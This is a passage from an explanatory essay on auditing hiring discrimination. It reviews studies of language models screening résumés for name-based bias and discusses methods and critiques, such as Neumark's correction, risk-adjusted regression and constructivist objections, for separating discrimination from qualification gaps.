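*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four newer models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. It compared surnames common among Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames. Surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, and a parallel test with American surnames showed little or no bias. But individual cases showed large differences. One model scored an IT résumé at 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar and the name Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two required qualifications, it gave the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Differences also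 occurred in the opposite direction, and the researchers picked these examples after seeing the results.

### Why the directions differ

One popular explanation is *post-training*, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, partly to reduce biased or offensive output. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that it may have overcorrected, as do An and colleagues. Gao and colleagues think post-training first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as the methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, because GPT-3.5 favoured White names in 2023, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither in 2026.

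The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these researchers compared a model before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues also tested only one model from 2023, from the GPT-3.5 family, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a later release in the same family favoured minority names. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men in several models from 2024, although Gao and colleagues' results would suggest no penalty or a bonus in models from that year. So a model's age doesn't fully explain the direction of its bias.

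The type of system matters too. HR Dive reported on a 2024 audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which AI tools preferred résumés with White names in 85% of tests and those with women's names in only 11%. These tools were embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers to measure how similar a résumé is to a job description, rather than writing answers as a chatbot does. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked chatbots for advice in situations such as a negotiation. Gaebler and colleagues note that it found disparities in the opposite direction to theirs.

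Even for one model, the result can depend on the form of the question. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. But when they scored the same CVs one at a time, the difference between men and women was negligible. Rozado argues that comparison exposes biases that remain hidden when a model scores each CV separately.

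Chen and Xiao (2026) are more sceptical of pairwise comparisons in *Beyond the Name*. They paired Australian résumés containing hints of ethnic background with versions without them, and asked nine models to pick the better candidate. When the models had to choose, one comparison with Anglo-Australian candidates produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao attribute the forced choices mainly to a preference for whichever résumé came first and to differences in how complete the résumés looked.

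Whether a forced choice is misleading depends on how an employer uses the software. If a recruiter asks for a score, a preference that appears only in forced comparisons may never affect anyone. But software that has to rank applicants must break ties, and a slight preference could then decide who gets an interview. The auditor should use the same format as the employer and vary the order of candidates, because order can matter a great deal. Most of the models Rozado tested favoured the first CV, while all four that Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to pick the stronger résumé when it came second. Two of those four picked it less than half the time when it came first.

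### What matching removes

All these audits estimate the effect of a name by removing the correlation between names and credentials. That correlation produces a qualification gap, so the audits would miss the gap even with better prompts or larger samples.

The difference between two groups' selection rates in a real pool has two parts. Let p_A(c) and p_B(c) be the proportions of groups A and B that have a particular set of credentials c. Let r_A(c) and r_B(c) be the rates at which the software advances applicants with those credentials and a name typical of each group. Then

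difference in selection rates = Σ p_B(c) × [r_A(c) − r_B(c)] + Σ [p_A(c) − p_B(c)] × r_A(c)

The first sum measures the effect of names by comparing people with the same credentials and different names. The second measures the effect of differences in credentials between the groups. In a matched-résumé audit, every résumé appears under both kinds of name, so p_A(c) equals p_B(c) for every c and the second sum is zero whatever the software does.

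In the earlier example, 50% of one group and 30% of the other held a credential, and the rule advanced 80% of holders and 20% of everyone else. Names had no effect on who advanced, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.12, which is the whole 12-point difference between the groups' advancement rates.

A matched-résumé audit would miss this difference even if the credential were useless. For example, years of experience barely predict performance, but an employer could hire on them alone and still pass any audit that changes only the applicants' names.

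An and colleagues assigned credentials at random instead of matching résumés in pairs, so that in a sample of 361,000 the fictitious Black and White applicants had almost exactly the same average education and experience. This has the same effect as matching, because the groups differ only in their names. Unlike matching, random assignment also lets the auditor estimate how much weight the model gives each credential. But the disparity this weight causes depends on how many people in each group hold the credential, which random assignment leaves out by design.

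Some choices that make a name swap cleaner also limit the bias it can detect. Gaebler and colleagues had good reason to replace applicants' colleges, since a man's name next to a women's college would have made no sense. But no historically Black college remained in the applications, so this part of their test would have missed a model that marked down every graduate of one.

The audit removes differences in credentials to test whether the employer treats people differently because of their names, so none of this is a defect for that purpose. People who think that only direct discrimination is unfair may want no other test. To learn about the second sum, an auditor needs real applicants, or fictitious ones whose credentials differ between groups as they do in reality.

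### Blinded résumés

Many employers try to prevent discrimination by removing names from applications before anyone reads them. When Gaebler and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by deleting names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signs of race or sex from the 801 real applications, the impact ratios barely changed.

The model may have inferred race and sex from the remaining information and treated the groups differently, which would be a hidden form of discrimination by proxy. Or it may have responded to real differences in experience or in the quality of interview answers, which would be the effect of a qualification gap. Blinding cannot distinguish these explanations, because neither depends on the name.

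The first explanation is at least possible. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict race and sex from the redacted documents, and its predictions were still quite accurate. They note that some clues may have remained, such as past jobs mostly held by one sex and dialects associated with a particular group.

Chen and Xiao tested how well models could infer an applicant's ethnic background from such clues without names or languages. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made versions of each that differed only in an "Additional Information" section about activities, interests and community work. Every applicant listed only English as a language. The models had to label each applicant as Anglo-Australian, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations, or answer that they could not tell. On average, they identified the intended background 76% of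 the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

If software can guess applicants' race, the blinding is incomplete, but that doesn't show that the software discriminates. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to score these résumés against a job description, any common difference between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. This is evidence against hidden discrimination in those models and jobs, though all the résumés met the mandatory criteria, and bias may be easier to find in borderline cases.

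### Models that cannot tell applicants apart

Passing a name-swap test can mean that software evaluates applicants fairly or that it barely evaluates them. If it gives everyone 90 out of 100, changing the name won't change the score. Such software will also pass an outcome audit, since everyone has the same chance of clearing any cut-off.

In Webster's audit, the fast version of Grok looked neutral about names partly because its scores hardly depended on anything else in the résumé either. Webster had eight public AI services, some in more than one version, rate résumés for jobs in finance, human resources (HR) and fraud prevention. For the finance and HR résumés, Grok gave the same average score under every type of name as it did with the name removed. Webster also submitted each résumé for the wrong job. For a post as HR manager, Grok gave 92 to both the HR résumé and the résumé of a call-centre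 manager with a degree in graphic design, and 89 to the finance résumé. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, devised a more systematic test. They used language models to write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. In each resulting pair, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. They asked nine models to choose the better candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often five of the models chose correctly for résumés written by Anthropic's Claude.

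| Model | One qualification differs | Three qualifications differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% |

In most of the errors, the model chose neither candidate. Only about 7% of the typical model's mistakes involved picking the weaker one. The average success rate was nine percentage points lower on real résumés from an online forum. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may well surpass these figures. But the test is easy, since two real candidates are seldom identical except for an extra qualification.

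A model can also identify good candidates accurately and still treat them differently because of their names. Castleman and colleagues had models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models chose white men least often overall. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, did show differences. The researchers therefore treat accuracy and fairness as properties that an auditor must test separately.

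An audit of yes-or-no decisions reveals little unless the résumés are close to the borderline, because a name cannot lower an applicant's chances if the model shortlists everyone. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted the applicant every time, with or without the qualifications. Most of Chen and Xiao's models also shortlisted every candidate.

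### When identical résumés are not equally informative

Another problem with audits of employers is that they can find a difference between two groups even when both have the same average ability and submit identical résumés, and the employer has no prejudice. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman described this problem in 1993, and Neumark sets it out formally in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

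Suppose that an employer invites an applicant if

x + u > b

where x is the quality that the résumé shows, u is the quality that it doesn't show, and b is the bar the applicant has to clear. In both groups, u follows a normal distribution with an average of zero. But its standard deviation, σ, is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so unseen quality varies more in group B. The chance of an invitation is Φ((x − b)/σ), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

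The table shows the chance of success for a résumé slightly below the bar and one slightly above it. In the last column, the employer is prejudiced and subtracts 0.25 from the quality of every applicant in group B.

| Résumé | Group A | Group B, no prejudice | Group B, penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the bar | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.5 above the bar | 69% | 63% | 57% |

An applicant with the weaker résumé needs unusually good unseen qualities to succeed. These are more common in group B, so group B does better. An applicant with the stronger résumé will succeed unless their unseen qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in group B, so group B does worse. An auditor would therefore report discrimination against group A when using weak résumés and against group B when using strong ones, although the employer applies the same standard to both groups. The last column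 shows the opposite mistake, where the prejudice and the wider spread cancel out exactly for weak résumés and the audit finds no discrimination.

Neumark offers two explanations for how u can affect a decision when the employer can't see it. Employers may guess at the missing information, and their guesses may vary more for one group than for another. Or unseen qualities may be worth more to some firms than to others.

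Treating two identical applications differently because of the names on them is direct discrimination as defined here, even if the difference is due only to the spread of unseen quality. Employers who assume that one group is worse on average also discriminate under US law, as Neumark acknowledges. But he argues that a difference due only to the spread of unseen quality should not count, because it depends on which résumés the researcher sent. Whether or not it counts, an audit at one level of résumé quality may be a poor guide to how the same employer treats applicants at another level.

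Neumark's correction uses the fact that credentials make less difference to a group whose unseen quality varies more. The auditor can recover the penalty in the table's last column as follows.

1. Convert each success rate into a number of standard deviations from the bar. Group A's rates of 31% and 69% become −0.5 and +0.5. Group B's rates of 31% and 57% become −0.5 and about +0.17.
2. Compare how much the better résumé helped. It moved group A by 1 and group B by 0.67, so the standard deviation in group B must be 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5 times as large.
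3. Multiply group B's values by 1.5 to put them on the same scale as group A's. They become −0.75 and +0.25.
4. Subtract group A's values. The difference is −0.25 for both résumés, which is the employer's penalty.

Researchers estimate all of this in a single regression. The method works only if the audit used résumés of different quality, and most audits have not. It also assumes that unseen quality is normally distributed and that a credential adds the same amount to an employer's opinion of an applicant in either group. The second assumption is questionable, because Lang and Manove proposed that Black students get extra schooling because employers put more weight on a diploma when the applicant is Black. If they do, researchers using the correction will mistake that extra weight for a difference in the spread of unseen quality.

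An auditor who varies several credentials can partly check the assumption. If only the spread differs, the effect of every credential should be smaller in one group by the same proportion. If a degree matters less for Black applicants but computer skills matter more, a difference in spread can't be the full explanation.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. Employers may give Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, or they may think Black applicants vary more in qualities a résumé doesn't show. If the second explanation is right, the simple comparison of callbacks probably understated the discrimination, because with callback rates around 10%, most of these résumés were well below the bar, where greater perceived variation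 raises an applicant's chance of a callback.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich applied the correction to every earlier study they could find with suitable data. More than 80 field experiments in 23 countries had appeared since 2000, and nearly all had found discrimination, but only ten had varied applicants' qualifications in the way the correction requires. Four of these were about renting homes, and their findings held after the correction. But in the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

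This weakens the case that hiring discrimination is as uniform as the original studies suggest, but it doesn't show that half of the discrimination they found was absent. The correction estimates an extra quantity from the same data, which makes the results less precise, so an estimate can lose statistical significance without becoming much smaller. The reanalysis also covers a small and varied group of studies, including ones on discrimination against Turkish applicants in Belgium, gay and lesbian applicants in Cyprus, and Malay applicants in Malaysia.

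### Does the problem affect software?

Software that ignores names gives the same score to résumés that differ only in name. Heckman and Siegelman's problem therefore does not arise, and an audit that finds no effect of names is correct.

When two résumés differ only in the name, an auditor can be confident that the name caused any consistent difference in how a language model scores them. But the size and direction of the effect may depend on the quality of the résumés. In Webster's audit, the fast version of Google's Gemini scored a highly qualified finance candidate 0.7 points higher with a Black woman's name than with a White woman's, but scored an underqualified fraud-prevention candidate 12.5 points lower. The jobs were different and Webster used only a few names, so quality may not be the whole explanation. Still, an audit that used only the finance résumé would have missed the larger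 difference. Testing résumés of several levels of quality, especially near the cut-off, is a sensible precaution.

The original problem can return if a model's scores vary randomly. In early tests, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on their five-point scale. If scores varied more for one group's names, the two groups could have the same average score and still clear a cut-off at different rates, as in the table. An auditor can check for this directly by submitting the same file to the software many times, which wouldn't work with an employer, who can't consider each copy as if it were new.

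When software only advises and a person decides, the problem fully applies to that person's decisions. A recruiter may see the same score for two applicants and trust it less for one of them.

### What else a name conveys

The correction for unseen quality also does not settle whether employers or models are reacting to race or to something else about a name, because names carry information about social class too. Webster cites research by Gaddis on how people perceive names, which found that names common among more educated Black mothers signal race less strongly than names common among less educated Black mothers. The same was true within other racial groups.

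Auditors who choose names that clearly signal race are likely to choose names that also suggest a poorer background, so an apparent racial penalty may partly be a class penalty. If they choose names that suggest a better-off family, some readers won't notice the race. Gaebler and colleagues chose the names that a statistical model could most confidently assign to one race and sex. These names signal race and sex strongly but may also signal class. They found that individual names had little effect beyond that of the group they represented, so a few odd names probably didn't produce the results. An association with class that most of a group's names share still could have.

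For a rejected applicant named Jamal, it may make little difference whether the software associated his name with being Black or with being poor. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to attribute the rejection to race alone. Some philosophers doubt that race can be varied on its own, even in principle.

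## Is a qualification gap a confounder or part of the discrimination?

Whether an auditor comparing two groups should hold their credentials fixed depends on which effect of group membership the auditor wants to measure. A diagram can show these effects as two paths. One runs from group membership to earlier treatment, such as schooling and first jobs, then to credentials, and then to the hiring decision. The other runs straight from group membership to the decision and represents an employer reacting to an applicant's race or sex itself.

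On this diagram, credentials are a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect on an outcome. An estimate of the total effect of group membership on a person's chances should let credentials vary, because holding them fixed would remove the part of the effect that passes through them. To find out how this employer treats applicants, an auditor should hold credentials fixed so that only the direct arrow remains. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a similar diagram by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued that only the direct arrow matters when judging whether an employer discriminates.

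In the earlier example, a rule that ignored names advanced 50% of group A and 38% of group B because fewer people in group B held a credential. If earlier mistreatment caused the whole credential gap, belonging to group B lowers an applicant's chance of advancing by 12 percentage points on average, while the effect of the employer's own treatment is zero.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) retells the well-known case of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women were accepted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one, but a larger share of women applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Comparing men and women within departments is the right way to find out whether admissions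 committees favoured men, but it leaves out any effect that being a woman had on the choice of department.

### When "confounder" is the right word

A *confounder* affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. A diploma earned at 18 can't affect the race a person was born into, so it can't confound the whole effect of race on hiring.

An auditor of the employer's own treatment is studying the effect of a different cause, the traits the employer perceives, such as the name on a résumé. Race influences both the name and, through earlier treatment, the credentials, so the two vary together in a real applicant pool. A raw comparison of callbacks by name would mix their effects, so the qualification gap does confound it. This is why matched-résumé audits hold credentials fixed.

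Some causes of a qualification gap come before group membership. Suppose a child's grandparents emigrated from a poor rural region. That history determines the child's ethnic group and may also determine how much money and education the family has. Even if schools and employers in the new country treated everyone alike, the group might have fewer credentials for a generation or two. Family history would then be a confounder, and it would be wrong to blame the whole gap on how the country treated the group.

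It is often unclear how much of this history to hold fixed. Parents' income may reflect where the family came from, but it may also reflect discrimination against the parents, as Neal and Johnson noted of Black families in the United States. Holding income fixed removes both influences. So the same variable can be partly a confounder and partly a mediator, depending on how far back we count discrimination.

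### Too few controls or too many

Without an experiment, researchers usually hold credentials fixed with a regression, which estimates the gap between groups among people who are alike on the variables it includes. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can go wrong.

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when the decision maker uses relevant information that the researcher doesn't have and that differs between groups. Jung and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who sees applicants' payment histories. If payment history is related to race and isn't in the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They consider this bias usual, because researchers can seldom measure everything relevant to a decision.

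Adding a control can even make the problem worse. Suppose that half of each group has high ability. In group A, 80% of the high-ability people and 40% of the others get a degree. Group B faces more obstacles, and the figures are 60% and 10%. An employer requires a degree, gives every graduate a test that measures ability perfectly, hires those who pass, and keeps no record of the scores. It will hire 40% of group A and 30% of group B. But among graduates, it will hire 67% of group A and 86% of group B, because a larger share of group B's graduates have high ability. A researcher who controlled for the degree would conclude that the employer favoured group B by 19 percentage points, although it gave every graduate the same test and used the same pass mark.

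The opposite problem, which the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*, arises when a researcher controls for something that should count as part of the disparity. In an extreme case, a study that controlled for the pitch of applicants' voices would find almost no sex discrimination. Jung and colleagues also mention redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

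Ayres's main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. In 1955, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began requiring a high school diploma for certain promotions. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, who were much less likely than White employees to have a diploma. The Court held that the requirement was illegal, regardless of the company's motive, because it had little to do with how well people did the job.

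A regression testing whether the company promoted Black employees less often could control for the diploma. As Ayres observed, this control would probably shrink the racial gap. But the case was about whether the diploma requirement itself shut Black workers out, and if it did, we would expect a smaller gap among people with the same diploma status.

In a later paper's supplement, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn this into a small model. Half of the employees are Black and half are White, and half have a diploma. Experience, E, runs from 0 to 1 and has the same distribution in every group. Only people with a diploma can get a promotion, and their chance of getting one equals E. Let ρ be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Then

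average gap, holding experience and diploma fixed = 0

average gap, holding only experience fixed = ρ/2

If ρ is −0.4, for example, 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma. The company promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees, and this gap of 20 percentage points disappears after controlling for the diploma. The model only requires race and having a diploma to be correlated, even if race didn't cause the difference in diplomas, so we can't tell from the size of the gap whether discrimination in schools or something else produced it.

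Audits shouldn't leave out every credential either. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) compare the diploma requirement in *Griggs* with a technology company's requirement that its software engineers have a computer science degree. Both requirements exclude Black applicants disproportionately, but the degree teaches skills that the job uses, so Grossman and colleagues regard the disparity it causes as justified. Most credentials fall between these cases. Even in *Griggs*, as Jung and colleagues concede, a diploma probably predicted performance a little. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their weight in the regression, though it is hard to say what the cap should be.

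### Comparing people with equal prospects

Jung and colleagues' solution, *risk-adjusted regression*, uses performance data to set the weights. They developed it for decisions such as loans and police searches, where the "risk" is a default or a hidden weapon. In hiring, the "risk" would be the chance that an applicant does the job well.

First, the researcher uses everything known about each applicant to estimate

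μ_i = Pr(applicant i would do well if hired | x_i, c_i)

where c_i is the applicant's group and x_i is all the other information. The researcher then compares the groups' selection rates at equal values of μ. If p_i is the applicant's chance of selection, the regression is

ln[p_i ÷ (1 − p_i)] = θ_c + g(μ_i)

The function g lets the chance of selection rise with an applicant's prospects. The coefficient θ_c is zero for the comparison group. For any other group, it measures how much higher or lower the odds of selection are than for comparison-group applicants with equal prospects. Credentials matter only through their effect on μ, so a diploma that doesn't change μ can't account for a gap between groups.

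The rule discussed earlier advances 80% of credential holders and 20% of everyone else. If neither the credential nor anything else on the résumé is related to performance, every applicant has the same μ. Group A's odds of advancing are 0.50 ÷ 0.50, or 1, and group B's are 0.38 ÷ 0.62, or 0.61. So θ is ln 0.61, about −0.49, and the regression flags the rule. If instead 80% of holders and only 40% of the others would do well, applicants with the same μ advance at equal rates in both groups, and θ is zero.

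But the method can be too lenient. Suppose that 72% of holders and 70% of non-holders would do well. Because μ still differs between the two groups, g can absorb the whole difference in their selection rates, and θ is again zero. Yet a two-point difference in performance is a poor reason to advance holders four times as often as non-holders. The method exposes an overrated credential only if other information, such as a finely graded test score, shows that some non-holders have the same prospects as holders.

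Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table shows the odds of being frisked compared with those for White pedestrians.

| Held fixed | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
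| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything hid most of the disparity, partly because the police forms included reasons such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for the chance of a weapon made the disparity larger than with no controls, because the White people police stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

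Jung and colleagues also simulated ten million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race, much as a hiring algorithm might ignore names. A regression with every control found almost no gap, correctly reflecting how officers treated race. But compared with White pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians.

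Comparing how the groups perform after selection can mislead, as Jung and colleagues show. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* for bank loans. If minority borrowers repay more reliably than White borrowers, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. But suppose that White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank lends to everyone whose chance is above 90%. White borrowers will repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%, even though the bank applied the same standard to both. The same could happen with performance ratings of new employees. An audit can avoid this mistake by comparing applicants who are equally likely to repay or to perform well.

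A single coefficient can also hide differences that point in opposite directions. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black ones, but among high-risk pedestrians the pattern reversed. An employer could also favour one group among weak applicants and another among strong ones, so a researcher should plot selection rates against μ before relying on an average.

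### Why hiring strains the method

Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed. In practice, the researcher estimates the chance of success from the people the employer hired:

f(c, x) = Pr(does well | hired, c, x)

and applies it to everyone. This works only if, among applicants with the same recorded information, those the employer rejected would have done as well as those it hired. Statisticians call this assumption *ignorability*.

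Employers interview applicants to pick the ones who will do well, and if they succeed, that assumption is false. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have no diploma, and the employer hires the 200 who interview best. Of these, 80% do well, while only 40% of the other 800 would have done well if hired. The true figure for all 1,000 is 48%, but a researcher without the interview results would put it at 80%. If group B has more people without diplomas, the employer will seem to have passed over many good candidates from group B, and the disparity will look less justified than it is.

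If an employer hires nobody without a diploma, it has no data on how such people perform, and the researcher has to find evidence elsewhere. In *Griggs*, the Court could point to employees without diplomas who had continued to do well in departments that now required one. New York's police data covered even the people least likely to be armed, because officers frisked them more than 40% of the time, but few employers hire from the bottom of their applicant pool.

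If a program alone decides who advances, and the auditor has all the information it used, nothing unrecorded can have influenced that decision. But people usually interview the applicants who advance, and their impressions affect who is hired and therefore whose job performance can be observed. A strict cut-off also leaves the auditor with no data on how applicants below it would perform in the job, unless the employer advances a few of them at random and hires some.

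Performance is also harder to measure than possession of a weapon. A frisk immediately shows, fairly clearly, whether someone has a weapon, whereas a new employee's first rating may come months later from a biased supervisor. Suppose that 60% of new employees in each group do well, but supervisors give good ratings to 60% of group A and only 50% of group B. The estimated prospects of group B's applicants will be too low, and an employer who rejects more of them will appear to have a good reason. Jung and colleagues advise including group membership in the estimate, because leaving it out can distort predictions. But when the ratings are biased, including it transfers that bias to μ.

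Jung and colleagues test how much missing information matters, although they can't remove the problem. They imagine an unrecorded factor that raises both the chance of selection and the chance of success, vary how common it is in each group, and recalculate θ. In the New York data, the disparities remained even when the factor tripled both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon. In the later version of their work, they instead ask how far, on average, the estimated risks could be from the true ones before the conclusion changed. Auditors could run the same test on an employer's data, although what a thorough interview reveals might well more than triple a candidate's odds of getting the job.

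The method also assumes that the decision maker cares only about the estimated chance of success. An employer may reasonably care about other things, such as whether a nurse can work nights. The researcher can control for these separately, but each added control may bring back included-variable bias.

### Can race be separated from credentials?

All of these methods assume that race can vary while credentials stay fixed, or the reverse. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake. To change someone's race and nothing else, a researcher has to treat race as skin colour or some other outward sign. But on a *constructivist* view, race is a social category that exists because of how institutions and people treat those they assign to it.

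Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare race and sex with religion. It would be strange to estimate the effect of being Catholic while holding fixed belief in the resurrection, attendance at Sunday Mass and acceptance of the pope's authority. These beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, so their relation to it is *constitutive* rather than causal. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but a Catholicism with none of them would be a different religion.

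Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the Berkeley diagram makes the same error. If being a man in our society partly means being expected to be good at mathematics, then choosing the mathematics department isn't simply a separate effect of sex. Similarly, if being Black in the United States partly means having worse schools and fewer job offers, then comparing Black and White applicants with equal credentials removes part of race rather than isolating it.

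A common reply is that audits test the employer's perception of race, not race itself. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) answer that perceptions of race have content too. They cite research finding that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A reader may therefore interpret the same fact differently depending on the name above it. For example, a prosecutor might read that two men, one Black and one White, were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The location is the same in both files, but it is surprising only in the White man's case.

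Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly criticize *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, in which Gaebler, Cai and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and White people with similar files at similar rates. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and said that their estimate did not cover the cumulative effects of discrimination in arrests and other earlier decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that those effects can't be set aside so easily, because earlier discrimination gave race the meaning that prosecutors now perceive. In their view, that discrimination partly constitutes the perception of race and is not a confounder.

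They conclude that choosing what to hold fixed is a moral decision. Suppose prosecutors charge White people more often than Black people with the same number of past arrests. This discriminates against White people only if prosecutors should ignore Black people's higher risk of arrest for the same behaviour. Similarly, in hiring, if group B had far fewer chances to get a first job, two years of experience may be more impressive in an applicant from group B. Giving that experience equal weight in every applicant reflects one of several views of fairness.

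### Replies to the objection

Weinberger accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that this makes audits incoherent. In his account, researchers change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. They change it to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. He compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings, which is possible even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. Researchers can't change whether a painting is authentic, but they can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer.

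He also gives a practical reason to keep causal tests. The law generally allows an employer to reject someone out of plain dislike, but not because of race. If asking whether race made the difference were meaningless, courts could not tell these cases apart.

The approach works best when one signal carries all the information about race, and Weinberger admits that it breaks down in more complex settings. In one experiment, actors re-enacted a 2016 presidential debate with the sexes of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump reversed, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton and thought he smiled too much. This doesn't show that Clinton faced no sexism, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A fair test might have had to change the smiles as well, and then perhaps the voice and the jokes, until nothing was left to hold fixed.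 Software that scores video interviews would be hard to audit for the same reason. Weinberger's account also can't separate race from class.

In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, Rose (2023) builds the constructivist view into an economic model. In the model, people use what they observe about someone both to judge the person's racial category and to make decisions, and they discriminate when they act on the identity they perceive. Researchers therefore need to measure the racial "first stage", Rose's term for how much the people they compare differ in perceived identity. Suppose a name swap changes the callback rate by 1.6 percentage points, but only 80% of recruiters read the names as intended. If the names affect callbacks only through perceived race, the effect of that perception is 1.6 ÷ 0.8, or 2 percentage points.

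Some auditors already make such checks. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about names before their experiment. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names, because respondents did not perceive them as Black. In their audit of language models, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had the models guess each applicant's race and sex.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* offers a more formal reply. It treats race as a high-level variable made up of more specific features, roughly as temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. Researchers have to state which features they count as part of race, and they can then hold the others fixed without contradiction. Two researchers might disagree about whether a degree from a historically Black college belongs on the list. They would then get different estimates of direct discrimination from the same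 data, and they could trace the difference to that disagreement.

### What survives for audits

None of this overturns the results of name-swap audits. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions that researchers have drawn from much of this work. They object to the idea that good method alone supports those conclusions. The objection about perception hardly applies to software that ignores names, because such software can't treat a degree differently under a different name. An auditor can check whether a language model does so by testing whether a degree adds as much to the score under one name as under another.

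The constructivists are right, however, that data alone can't determine which credentials to hold fixed. Weinberger says much the same. He argues that counting only the direct arrow as discrimination rests on a moral assumption that employers may consider qualifications. That assumption is easier to defend for a software engineer's degree than for the diploma Duke Power required, and it is doubtful for many experience requirements because years of experience are only weakly linked to performance. Grossman and colleagues warn that when researchers control for a variable, they implicitly accept it as free of racial motivation, and that they often control for too many.

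An auditor can at least make the choice of controls visible by reporting the disparity with no controls, with controls for estimated performance, and with controls for everything on file. For Black pedestrians in New York, the corresponding odds were about 1.7, 2.0 and 1.2 times those of White pedestrians. Publishing only the last figure would have made a police department look much fairer than publishing all three.

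## How much of a hiring gap can be traced to earlier discrimination?

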